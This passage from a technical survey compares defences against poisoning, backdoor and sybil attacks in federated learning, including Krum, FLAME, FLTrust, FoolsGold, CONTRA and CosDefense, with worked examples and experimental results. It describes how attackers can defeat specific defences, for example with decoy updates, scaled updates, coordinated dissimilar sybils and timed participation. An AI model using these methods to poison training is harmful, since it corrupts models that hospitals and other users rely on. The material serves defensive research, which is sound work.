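In the example with seven clients, $\kappa$ is 10. The honest updates have an average squared distance of 0.8 from (4, 4), so the output is at most √8, about 2.8, from that point, whatever the two attackers send. Since (4, 4) has length 5.7, the output is at most 30 degrees off the honest direction. For 100 clients and 20 attackers, $\kappa$ is 8, and a batch of under 1,000 is enough to keep the output pointing downhill, compared with 130,000 before. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, tightened the bounds for Krum further.

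The factor $\kappa$ multiplies the full spread of the honest updates, which is about $\zeta^2 + \sigma^2/b$. With $\zeta^2 = 4$, $m = 1$ and $\kappa = 8$, the permitted squared error is at least 32 however large the batch, so the bound no longer guarantees anything about direction. Blanchard and colleagues could assume IID data because they were writing about data centres, where machines can draw at random from a shared pool. They list biased distribution of data among machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failure, but in federated learning an ordinary honest client with unusual data fits that description.

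### Using more than one update

Krum uses one client's gradient and discards the rest. In the published reviews of the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (NIPS 2017), reviewers objected to this. The experiments used two small datasets, MNIST and a set of 4,601 emails for spam detection, and honest clients computed gradients on batches of only three examples. Krum did much better than averaging once a third of the clients were Byzantine, but much worse when nobody attacked. One reviewer doubted that anyone would accept the worse performance unless they were sure of an attack.

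Multi-Krum discards less of the clients' work by averaging the $m_K$ updates with the lowest scores. In the seven-client example, setting $m_K = 5$ averages exactly the five honest updates. If the honest clients' batch errors are independent, this cuts the noise variance to a fifth of that of a single update.

The usual setting is $m_K = n-f$, the number of honest clients if $f$ clients are attackers. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) uses it, following the original experiments. A reviewer pointed out in 2017 that this setting assumes the server knows $f$. The original proof by Blanchard and colleagues also doesn't cover it, because the proof requires $n - m_K > 2f+2$, and substituting $m_K = n-f$ gives $f > 2f+2$, which is never true.

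Other papers have supplied the missing proofs for Multi-Krum. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report for a system called AggregaThor, proved that Multi-Krum has a weak form of Byzantine resilience and that training with it converges. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is a robust aggregation rule. They bound how far its output can be from the honest average, and show that these bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic settings.

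Having too few clients can void Krum's original guarantee even if no one attacks. In a study of medical datasets, Malkani marked Krum and Multi-Krum as invalid for four hospitals with one attacker and for six with two. With $n$ hospitals and $f$ attackers, both cases have $n = 2f+2$, and the original proof divides by $n-2f-2$, which is zero. The adapted versions avoid this. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises the tolerance of Multi-Krum to any $f$ below $n/2$ by adding one more neighbour to each score. For four hospitals with one attacker, adapted Krum has $\kappa = 9$, so the guarantee exists but is loose.

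Zhang and colleagues report that Krum, Multi-Krum and similar rules effectively mitigate simple attacks, in which participants send random noise or updates with the sign reversed. Newer attacks use updates that fall within the normal variation among honest updates.

### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence against backdoors, the attacks for which the third premise is weakest. The paper divides backdoored models into three types, and the defence has a separate step for each. Some point in a clearly different direction from the honest models. Others point in nearly the same direction as the honest models but are very long, because the attacker has scaled them up. The rest resemble honest models in both direction and length, so comparing them reveals little.

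In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the cosine distance, $1-\cos$, between every pair of clients' models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying in dense regions and labels the others as outliers. The smallest permitted group is just over half of the clients, so there can be only one group. The server drops everyone outside it.
3. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the previous global model, and takes the median $S_t$ of these lengths over all clients, including those it has just dropped.
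4. It shortens any remaining update longer than $S_t$ to exactly $S_t$, and averages the remaining updates with equal weights.
5. It adds random Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$.

Suppose five clients send updates of length 4, 5, 6, 7 and 50. The median is 6, so the server shortens the last two updates to that length, multiplying them by 0.86 and 0.12. If most clients are honest, attackers cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths. The median also adapts as honest updates get shorter during training.

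The minimum group size distinguishes FLAME from earlier defences that always split the clients into two groups and removed the smaller one. Such a defence removes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also defeat it by having a few malicious clients send random models as decoys. The decoys form one group, and the backdoored models end up in the other with the honest ones. FLAME treats both the decoys and any detectable backdoored models as outliers, however many kinds of malicious model there are.

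Nguyen and colleagues say that scaling up an update doesn't affect the cosine distances in step 1. That is true for distances between updates, but their published algorithm compares the clients' full models, which all contain the same starting weights, so every cosine is close to 1. If the starting weights are (100, 0) and the update is (3, 4), the client's model is (103, 4), about 2 degrees from the start. With an update ten times as long, the model is (130, 40), about 17 degrees away. A client that scales up its update is therefore more likely to become an outlier when full models are compared, and so is an honest client that trained with too high a learning rate.

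The noise in step 5 comes from differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness so that an output reveals little about any one training example. FLAME uses $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how strong the privacy guarantee is. The idea is that if the model barely depends on any small set of examples, it cannot depend much on those that carry a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues give a formal argument for linear models only and rely on experiments for neural networks.

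Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but at a high price. In one experiment, a server selected 100 clients per round, 40 of them malicious, to train a model that detects attacks on household devices. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on normal inputs:

| Noise level | Noise only | With clustering | With clustering and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
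| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Without the other steps, noise strong enough to remove the backdoor entirely also cut accuracy to 54.2%. Adding those steps removed the backdoor with a tenth of the noise and kept accuracy at 100%.

Clustering can increase the share of malicious updates. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random 5 to 20% of its data so that the malicious updates would fill the gap between the two groups. Honest clients made up 60% of the total but sent only about a third of the updates that passed the filter, probably because the attackers' updates were closer to one another than the honest ones were. The attack succeeded every time with clustering alone, but never when the server also used clipping and noise.

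On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues tested a backdoor attack in which the attacker constrains training to keep the malicious model close to honest ones. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the targeted inputs. Krum raised this to 100%. It applies its one chosen update at full strength, whereas averaging dilutes each malicious update. FLAME reduced the success rate to 0% and kept accuracy at 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. These are 2021 results on models with up to 20 million weights. As its design implies, FLAME failed once more than half of the clients were malicious.

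### FLTrust: a reference in place of a majority

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) argues that robust rules remain vulnerable because any client might be malicious from the server's perspective. It proposes that the server collect a small clean dataset, called the root dataset. A hundred examples are usually enough. For digit recognition, the server's operator can pay people to label some images.

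In each round, the server trains on the root dataset in the same way as a client and obtains its own update $g_0$. It gives client $i$ a trust score, the cosine between the client's update and its own, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by the scores:

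$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

Finally, it moves the model by $\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The server uses its own update only to determine the scores and the length, and leaves it out of the average.

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and three clients respond:

| Client | Update | Cosine with (3, 4) | Trust score | Rescaled update |
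|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B, honest | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| C, attacker | (−40, −30) | −0.96 | 0 | not used |

The result is $[0.96\,(4,3) + 0.80\,(0,5)]/1.76$, or about (2.2, 3.9). A plain average would have been (−12, −8.7), which points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The method deliberately enlarges client B's short update fivefold. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to be honest, and that enlarging them reduces the attackers' share.

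Cao and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time on MNIST, with digits spread somewhat unevenly over the clients. The full method had a 5% error rate without an attack. Training on the root dataset alone gave 21%, so the clients' updates did improve the model. When the server kept negative scores, the error was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, an attack that enlarges malicious updates raised the error to 94%.

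The main IID experiment also used MNIST. Cao and colleagues divided the images evenly at random among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All of them took part in each of 2,000 rounds, computing one step on 32 images. The model was a small convolutional network. Krum received the exact number of attackers, which helps it. The table gives the error rates, including those of the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value separately for each weight:

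| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Flipped labels | 6% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Designed against Krum | 10% | 90% | 7% | 4% |
| Designed against the median and a related rule | 16% | 10% | 13% | 4% |
| Designed against FLTrust | 8% | 10% | 13% | 4% |

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Krum has a 10% error with no attack because it uses one batch of 32 images per round, while the average uses 3,200. An attack designed for Krum made the model no better than guessing among ten digits, even though the data were IID and far fewer than half the participants were attackers. This doesn't contradict Krum's theorem, because batches of 32 are much too small to satisfy its noise condition unless the gradient is very long.

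On the same IID split, FLTrust's error rate was similar to that of averaging without an attack, even when over 60% of clients were malicious and used the attack designed against FLTrust. No majority-based rule could do this. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

They also prove a bound for any number of attackers, which likewise assumes IID data, meaning that each client's data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. It applies to strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, unlike the losses of neural networks. The guaranteed distance from the best model shrinks only as one over the square root of the root dataset's size, and it grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 100 root examples and 100,000 weights, the bound multiplies the noise by about 60, so the theorem does little to explain why 100 examples worked so well in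 practice.

### A clean dataset that resembles only some clients

FLTrust compares every client's update with one computed from a single root dataset, so the scores depend on which clients' data that dataset resembles. Suppose ten equally large groups of clients each hold images of a different digit, and the root dataset contains only 1s. By the group formula from the previous section, the expected cosine between the server's update and that of a client with 7s is negative once $m$ falls below $\zeta^2/9$. Below that threshold, the client's trust score is zero or close to it, and its images have almost no influence on the model, even though it has followed its instructions. Clients with 1s keep high scores. An attacker who wants the model to mislabel 7s also faces less opposition, because the honest clients with 7s contribute almost nothing to the average.

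Cao and colleagues tested the reverse situation, where the clients' data were IID and only the root dataset was skewed. They drew a growing share of its 100 images from a single class. A share of 10% matches the clients' data.

| Share of the root dataset from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with no attack | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Error with flipped labels | 4% | 4% | 5% | 78% | 84% |
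| Error under the attack designed against Krum | 4% | 7% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Error under the attack designed against FLTrust | 4% | 8% | 12% | 90% | 90% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone running such a system. At 80%, accuracy without an attack looks normal, so the server has no sign that its protection is gone. Once attackers appear, flipping labels is enough to ruin the model.

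When the root dataset contained only one class, training suffered even without an attack. One likely reason is that the server rescales every client's update to the length of its own update, which soon shrinks toward zero, as it does for a client whose data are very narrow. Training then slows almost to a halt.

Cao and colleagues conclude that FLTrust works as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the overall training data, which the server cannot see. The root dataset must also be clean, and they warn that someone could poison it if it comes from the internet, or that an insider could tamper with it.

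### The majority in each round

The server compares only the updates it receives, so an honest majority in the whole population is not enough if only some clients take part in each round. For Krum, the condition $n \ge 2f+3$ applies to each round, where $n$ is the number of clients taking part and $f$ is the number of attackers among them.

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculated how often this fails in networks with unreliable connections, such as satellite links. In their main example, 30 of 200 clients are malicious, and each client joins a round independently with the same probability. The aggregation rule stops being safe when malicious clients make up 33% of a round. When each client joins with a probability of 2%, more than 21% of rounds reach that limit, even though only 15% of all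 clients are malicious.

An average round then has four clients, so chance matters a great deal. A round of three is unsafe if it contains at least one attacker, which happens 39% of the time. A round of four is unsafe if it contains at least two, which happens 11% of the time. One extra client can greatly raise or lower the risk, depending on how the threshold is rounded to a whole number of attackers.

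The figure for Krum is worse under the same model. Rounds with one or two clients always violate its condition, even if everyone is honest, and rounds with three or four violate it if there is any attacker. In total, about 45% of rounds with at least one participant fall outside the guarantee. In contrast, if a server draws 50 clients at random from a population with 15% attackers, the chance of violating Krum's condition is below one in a million.

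Maric and Abbas point out that an attack does not necessarily succeed in a round outside the guarantee. In their simulation, malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates and the server used the coordinate-wise median. With 30% participation, the model's squared error fell below 0.001 within 300 rounds. With 3% participation, it stayed at around 0.01.

One remedy that was tested is for the server to skip any round with fewer than eight clients, which removed the error spikes but slowed training. Another is for it to hold updates over until it has eight, which kept most of the speed. Neither guarantees the condition, since a random group of eight still contains three or more attackers about one time in ten. Holding updates over also means comparing some computed from older versions of the model, which would differ from the rest even if every client were honest and had the same data.

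Attackers can also choose when to participate. If each malicious client in this example joins a round with a probability of 10% and each honest client with 2%, a round has on average 3.0 malicious and 3.4 honest clients. Attackers then make up about 47% of a typical round, although they are 15% of the population.

Many experiments on changing participation stay well away from this danger. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with 60 to 90 clients per round from a population of 100, of which 25 were malicious. Even if all 25 had taken part in the smallest round, they would have made up only 42% of it, so FLAME's majority condition could not fail. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but it needs some honest updates in every round. If only attackers take part, they control the direction of the step even when their scores are very low, because the server divides by the sum of those scores.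 They cannot control the step's length, and each update they send must have a positive cosine with the server's.

A majority of clients may hold a minority of the data, and Malkani examined what happens to robust rules when the server weights updates by the number of examples. In one dataset of skin images from six centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median always equals that centre's update, whatever the other five send. Safety then depends entirely on whether that centre is honest, however many of the others are.

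## Treating excess similarity as a sign of collusion

Krum, FLAME and the median all need an honest majority, which sybils can take away. FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't need one. It treats close agreement between clients as a reason for suspicion, on the following argument:

1. Honest clients hold different data, so their updates differ.
2. Sybils work toward one goal, so their updates are unusually alike.
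3. Clients that keep sending near-duplicates are therefore probably run by one party.
4. So the server should give near-duplicates little or no weight.

The first premise is the opposite of the one in Krum, whose original proof assumes $\zeta^2 = 0$. Here a large $\zeta^2$ helps, because it makes honest clients' updates less alike. The second premise depends on the attacker, who can design updates that are not alike. FoolsGold also requires at least one honest client with correct data for every class, since otherwise no weighting of the updates could produce a model that recognises that class.

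### FoolsGold step by step

In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far, which gives the client's history $H_i$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, counting important weights of the model more heavily than unimportant ones.
3. It records each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_{j\neq i} c_{ij}$.
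4. If client $j$ has a higher maximum than client $i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
5. It gives each client a raw weight $a_i = 1-\max_j c_{ij}$, using the similarities after pardoning, and divides all the raw weights by the largest one.
6. It stretches the differences between the results with a logit function, $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}+0.5\right)$, and clips anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
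7. It multiplies each client's new update by that client's final weight and adds the products to the model.

Without the importance weighting in step 2, sybils could make their updates look different from one another by changing model weights that don't affect predictions. For example, some pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect a prediction. FoolsGold measures importance by the size of the weights in the model's output layer. It can ignore the small ones or count every weight in proportion to its size. For deep networks it compares only the output layer, because the effect of earlier layers on a prediction is harder to trace.

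Because step 3 uses the maximum similarity, a client loses its weight if it has even one near-duplicate. If the server instead averaged each client's similarity to all the others, two sybils among a hundred honest clients would look ordinary.

### From cosines to weights

Suppose one client in the round resembles nobody, so that its raw weight is 1 and the rescaling changes nothing. With $\kappa = 1$, the other clients get these weights:

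| Highest cosine after pardoning | Raw weight | Logit value | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.89 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 0 |

Clients below a cosine of about 0.38 keep their full weight and clients above about 0.62 lose all of it, so nearly every client ends up at one extreme or the other. (In the algorithm as printed, changing $\kappa$ moves only the first of these cut-offs. The convergence proof in the 2020 paper uses formulas in which both move. The two agree at $\kappa = 1$, the value in all the experiments.)

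The logit step matters most when there are many sybils. If the histories of 990 sybils have a cosine of 0.98 with one another, each sybil has a raw weight of only 0.02, but their combined weight is 19.8. The single honest client that holds the digit under attack has a weight of 1. In the 2018 experiment on the sorted digits, a two-to-one advantage was enough for the attack to succeed. The logit step sets all 990 sybil weights to zero.

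Pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble sybils. Suppose an honest client has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the same sybils and less with everyone else. Without pardoning, its final weight is 0.09. With pardoning, the server multiplies 0.6 by 0.6/0.98, the ratio of the client's maximum similarity to the sybils' maximum. The result is 0.37, and the client keeps its full weight. Pardoning doesn't help the sybils, because each has another sybil with the same maximum, which makes the ratio between them 1.

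### The 2020 evaluation

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets. Each honest client held all the data for one class, so there were as many honest clients as classes.

| Dataset | Content | Honest clients | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 images of digits | 10 | softmax classifier |
| VGGFace2 | 7,380 photographs of ten people | 10 | two pre-trained image networks, the larger with 128 million weights |
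| KDDCup99 | 494,020 records of network traffic | 23 | softmax classifier |
| Amazon | 1,500 product reviews | 50 | softmax classifier |

The attackers relabelled one class as another. They joined as a single client, as five sybils, or as several groups with different targets at once. In the most extreme test, 990 sybils joined ten honest clients that held MNIST digits, so 99% of the clients were malicious. FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the most extreme one, while keeping accuracy high. Larger groups of sybils were easier for it to detect because they gave the server more near-duplicates to find.

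Multi-Krum did badly on the sorted digits even though the experimenters gave it the exact number of sybils. It removed honest clients because their updates were further apart than the sybils'. FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils and ten honest clients.

Sorting data by class gives FoolsGold the most favourable conditions, so Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped. They used five sybils and ten honest clients on MNIST and VGGFace2. They drew 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each client's data evenly from all classes, setting the share separately for sybils and honest clients. In all 25 combinations, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted test images. Even when only a tenth of each sybil's data was poisoned, the sybils' updates still resembled one another more than honest updates did.

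The main runs switched off two of the steps above. The server compared only the current round's updates, with no history, and it did not weight them by importance. The headline results therefore come from single-round cosines followed by pardoning, rescaling and the logit step. Separate tests covered individual elements:

- History: with five sybils, 80% poisoned data and batches of a single example, the attack got through without the history and failed with it. Single-example gradients are so noisy that even sybils with the same data look unrelated in any one round.
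- Pardoning: on the network-traffic data, removing it left the attack rate negligible but raised the error on the attacked class, because the server was now penalising honest clients.
- Logit: without it, the 990 sybils won.

### Lone attackers, false positives and coordination

FoolsGold needs at least two malicious clients because it looks for similarity between their updates. It performed worst in the tests with one attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule designed for a few outliers. In one MNIST test, five sybils attacked while another client tried to replace the whole model with a single update. Multi-Krum with $f = 1$ stopped only the model replacement, FoolsGold stopped only the sybils, and the two together stopped both attacks.

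In the lone-attacker test on network traffic, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker, and the model became worse at that client's class. The attacker was relabelling hostile traffic as normal, so its updates raised the score for "normal", as did those of the honest client, which held normal traffic. Pardoning did not help, possibly because these two clients were each other's closest match. Their maximum similarities would then be equal, and pardoning only acts when one client's maximum is higher than the other's.

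Sybils can also coordinate to look less alike. Fung and colleagues built one such attack, which succeeded on MNIST when the server compared all the weights. When the server compared only the most important 10%, the attack rate fell to nearly zero. Comparing only 1% reduced the model's accuracy because honest clients then appeared to collude. A second attack exploited the server's memory of past updates and could defeat FoolsGold given enough sybils. Fung and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to tune this attack without knowing how many honest clients there are and what data they hold, but they list coordinated sybils among the attacks FoolsGold does not handle well.

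### Networks in which nobody sees every update

Like Krum, FoolsGold compares every pair of clients, which took under 1.5 seconds with 50 clients in the 2020 prototype. In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) confirmed that FoolsGold resists sybils much better than plain averaging when a central server runs it, but doubted that it can scale to very large systems.

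In a network without a server, each peer combines its own model with those of its neighbours, so FoolsGold's protection depends heavily on who is connected to whom. A peer with two sybils among its neighbours can notice that their models are similar, but a peer with only one has no second sybil to compare it with, however many the same party has placed elsewhere. SybilWall, a method designed for these networks, has peers pass on signed histories of more distant peers, so that a peer can compare its neighbour with a sybil several connections away. Against SybilWall, attackers that used few sybils did better than attackers that used many.

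### Honest clients with the same kind of data

IID data contradict FoolsGold's first premise, yet the defence passed the 2020 tests across a grid of data overlaps that included IID clients, probably in part because its history was turned off. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, as in the earlier examples, two IID clients with batches of 50 have an expected cosine of 0.33 in a single round, which is low enough for both to keep full weight. If the server sums their gradients over 100 rounds, the expected cosine rises to 0.98. Summing over rounds helps the server detect sybils with noisy gradients, but it also makes honest clients with similar data look like sybils.

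The rescaling in step 5 is meant to deal with this. If every honest client has a highest cosine of 0.90, every raw weight is 0.10, and dividing by the largest restores them all to 1. But this works only if the clients are almost equally similar. Take six honest clients that form three pairs, where the members of a pair are slightly more alike than clients from different pairs:

| Pair | Highest cosine | Raw weight | After rescaling | Final weight |
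|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E and F | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |

A difference of 0.07 in the cosine separates a client with full weight from one with no weight. The convergence proof in the 2020 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the ideal updates of any two honest clients have a cosine of at most 0.38. The proof does not cover IID clients, because their ideal updates are identical and so have a cosine of 1.

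Awan, Luo and Li, in *CONTRA*, published in 2021, measured the cost in a larger system. They divided MNIST among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, with label-flipping attackers among them. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 90% accuracy. The table shows their results for FoolsGold and for CONTRA, the defence they propose, as accuracy followed by attack success rate:

| Clients' data | Malicious clients | FoolsGold | CONTRA |
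|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly IID | 5% | 83.7% / 2.1% | 88.0% / 1.0% |
| Nearly IID | 20% | 79.6% / 4.3% | 85.2% / 1.9% |
| Nearly IID | 50% | 74.6% / 4.2% | 82.3% / 2.2% |
| Nearly one digit each | 5% | 73.4% / 0.0% | 76.0% / 0.0% |
| Nearly one digit each | 20% | 68.0% / 4.2% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Nearly one digit each | 50% | 66.6% / 3.2% | 70.4% / 1.5% |

FoolsGold kept the attack success rate low throughout, but on nearly IID data with only five attackers it lowered accuracy by about six points. Awan and colleagues attribute such losses to the defence mistakenly penalising honest clients. The lower figures in the bottom half are harder to interpret, since skewed data slow training under any rule.

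They also repeated the 2020 setup with ten honest clients and five sybils. With sorted digits the attack never succeeded, which matches the original. With IID data it succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the original. The defence is still strong in that case, but it was weakest there because the first premise fails, as the argument predicts.

### CONTRA: averages and reputations

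CONTRA keeps FoolsGold's history, pardoning, rescaling and logit step, and changes two things. The first change is to replace the highest cosine with the average of a client's $k$ highest cosines. An honest client no longer loses its weight just for resembling one other client. But a small group of sybils can now escape detection because averaging lowers their scores. If $k = 5$ and a sybil has a cosine of 0.98 with its one partner and 0.1 with everyone else, the average is 0.28 and the sybil keeps its full weight. Awan and colleagues suggest choosing $k$ from the estimated number of attackers, but FoolsGold was designed to work without such an estimate.

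The second change is a reputation score that affects which clients take part. All clients start with the same score. After each round, the server lowers the score of every participant whose average similarity exceeds a threshold and raises the scores of the others. It then favors clients with high scores when choosing who trains next. Suspicious clients therefore lose influence through both smaller weights and fewer invitations. So do honest clients that the check misjudges, and they have fewer chances to recover because scores change only in the rounds a client attends.

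CONTRA's accuracy was four to five points higher than FoolsGold's, and attacks succeeded about 1% of the time instead of about 3%, averaged over all settings on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 2.2 million loans. The gap in attack success was larger for backdoors. On MNIST, with a third of the clients malicious, a backdoor worked 18% of the time against FoolsGold and 2.9% against CONTRA.

This approach remains weak against a lone attacker. CONTRA's accuracy was 85.2% with 20 malicious clients but 81.2% with one, and the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 8.4%. Adding Multi-Krum raised accuracy with one attacker to 84.9% and cut the attack success rate to 2.7%.

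### CosDefense: too similar to the model

A server can also look for excess similarity without comparing clients with each other. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, compare each client's update with the current weights of the global model. Their method, CosDefense, uses only the last layer, where they found that differences in clients' data are clearest.

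Yaldiz and colleagues reason that an honest update late in training corrects the remaining errors, so its direction has little to do with the direction of the weights. In their measurements, the average cosine between updates and weights rose sharply when attackers began sending updates designed to turn the combined step against the true gradient. They interpret a high cosine as a sign that an update holds the model in place instead of moving it.

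In each round, the server takes the absolute value of every client's cosine with the global weights, rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, and removes every client at or above their mean. Suppose seven honest clients have absolute cosines of 0.01 to 0.07 and three attackers have 0.30. After rescaling, the attackers are at 1, the honest clients are at 0.21 or below, and the mean is 0.37, so the server removes all three attackers and no honest clients.

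But if ten honest clients have evenly spaced scores from 0.010 to 0.019, the rescaled values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the server removes five of them. Unless all the scores are equal, the server removes at least one client in every round, even when no one is attacking. This loss may be tolerable when the server samples new clients each round, but if the same clients always score highest, the server keeps removing them.

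Yaldiz and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and ten taking part in each round. The data were moderately skewed, and the attack began in round 200 of 1,000. The table gives the final accuracy, where 10% is what guessing would achieve:

| Dataset | Plain average | Krum | Clipping and median | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 10% | 10% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
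| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

The comparison puts Krum at a disadvantage. With ten clients per round, Krum's condition fails when four or more are malicious, which happens in about 35% of rounds if 30 of 100 clients are malicious. Still, CosDefense recovered under the same conditions. It needs neither a history of updates nor a second attacker, so it avoids two of FoolsGold's weaknesses. However, the evidence covers only one kind of untargeted attack, and an attacker whose updates don't resemble the global model would not trigger the check.

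### Sybils less alike than honest hospitals

The clearest independent test of FoolsGold's two premises comes from medicine. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, divided 546,028 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, among ten simulated hospitals with death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%. Together the hospitals trained a small network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Sybils joined in the tenth of 50 rounds, and the version of FoolsGold tested used the history but not the importance weighting.

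Without an attack, FoolsGold reached an AUC of 0.889. When the sybils all sent the same random vector, it stayed at 0.888, even when they made up 60% of the participants. When ten sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, FoolsGold reached 0.892, while Krum fell to 0.113 and the coordinate-wise median to 0.186 because both of those rules need an honest majority, which no longer existed.

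The result reversed when the sybils sent updates that were less alike. Five such sybils, a third of the participants, began with about a third of the total weight and had all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. The honest hospitals had different death rates but were all learning from similar medical patterns, so their updates were more alike than the sybils' updates. FoolsGold therefore removed the hospitals. The rescaling made this worse because it gives full weight to the clients least similar to any other, which here were the attackers.

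Krum did well against these sybils, with an AUC of 0.897 even when they made up half of the participants, because their scattered updates were far from all the others. But it failed when the same number of sybils sent identical vectors, because it selected one of those vectors. An attacker that knows which of the two rules the server uses can send whichever kind of update that rule fails to reject.

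### Three identical updates

The conflict between the two readings is easiest to see without noise. Ten clients each send an update of length 1. Three updates are identical, and the other seven are perpendicular to one another and to these three. The squared distance is 0 between identical updates and 2 between perpendicular ones. The server assumes at most three attackers, so Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its five nearest neighbours.

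| | Squared distances to the five nearest | Krum score | Highest cosine | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three identical updates | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the seven others | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Krum selects one of the three identical updates and discards the other nine, while FoolsGold gives all three zero weight and sums the other seven. The rules lead to opposite choices about which participants to trust, even though they compute nearly the same quantities from the same ten vectors.

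If the three are sybils, FoolsGold is right and Krum has let the attacker control the round. But they might also be three hospitals in one network that train on a shared patient database. In that case FoolsGold has excluded those hospitals' patients from the model, and Krum has excluded everyone else's. The server can't tell the two situations apart from the updates, because it would receive the same numbers in both. Summing over more rounds doesn't help if the three keep sending identical updates. An honest client can also look like a sybil if someone else copies its update to collect a reward.

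Counting the three clients as one would be a compromise. The shared patients would count once, as they should, and a group of sybils would have no more influence than one attacker. Neither rule does this. In practice, updates are seldom identical, so the server would still have to decide how similar two clients' updates must be before it counts them as one client.

Some newer methods combine both readings of similarity. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) multiplies two scores for each client. The first rises as the client gets closer to the others, but ignores its nearest neighbours, since these could be accomplices. The second measures how much the updates in the client's immediate neighbourhood vary, and is zero if they are all the same. The server then drops the $f$ clients with the lowest products. In the example with $f = 3$, all ten clients have the same first score, but the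 three identical ones have a second score of zero. ProDiGy therefore drops them, as FoolsGold does, and would make the same mistake with the three hospitals.

Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who the clients are. In the system that Tertulino and colleagues propose, a licensing authority issues each hospital a digital credential, and the server accepts updates only from credential holders. This kept out all the sybils, whatever they sent, and the AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. With such credentials, three identical updates would be known to come from three real hospitals.

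Credentials do not prevent a real hospital from sending bad updates. When the two largest hospitals reversed their outcome labels, the AUC fell to 0.411 if the server averaged the accepted updates but stayed at 0.893 if it took the coordinate-wise median. The median limited the damage because two hospitals out of ten are a minority, and the credentials kept them from registering as more than two participants.

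## Free-riders and copied updates

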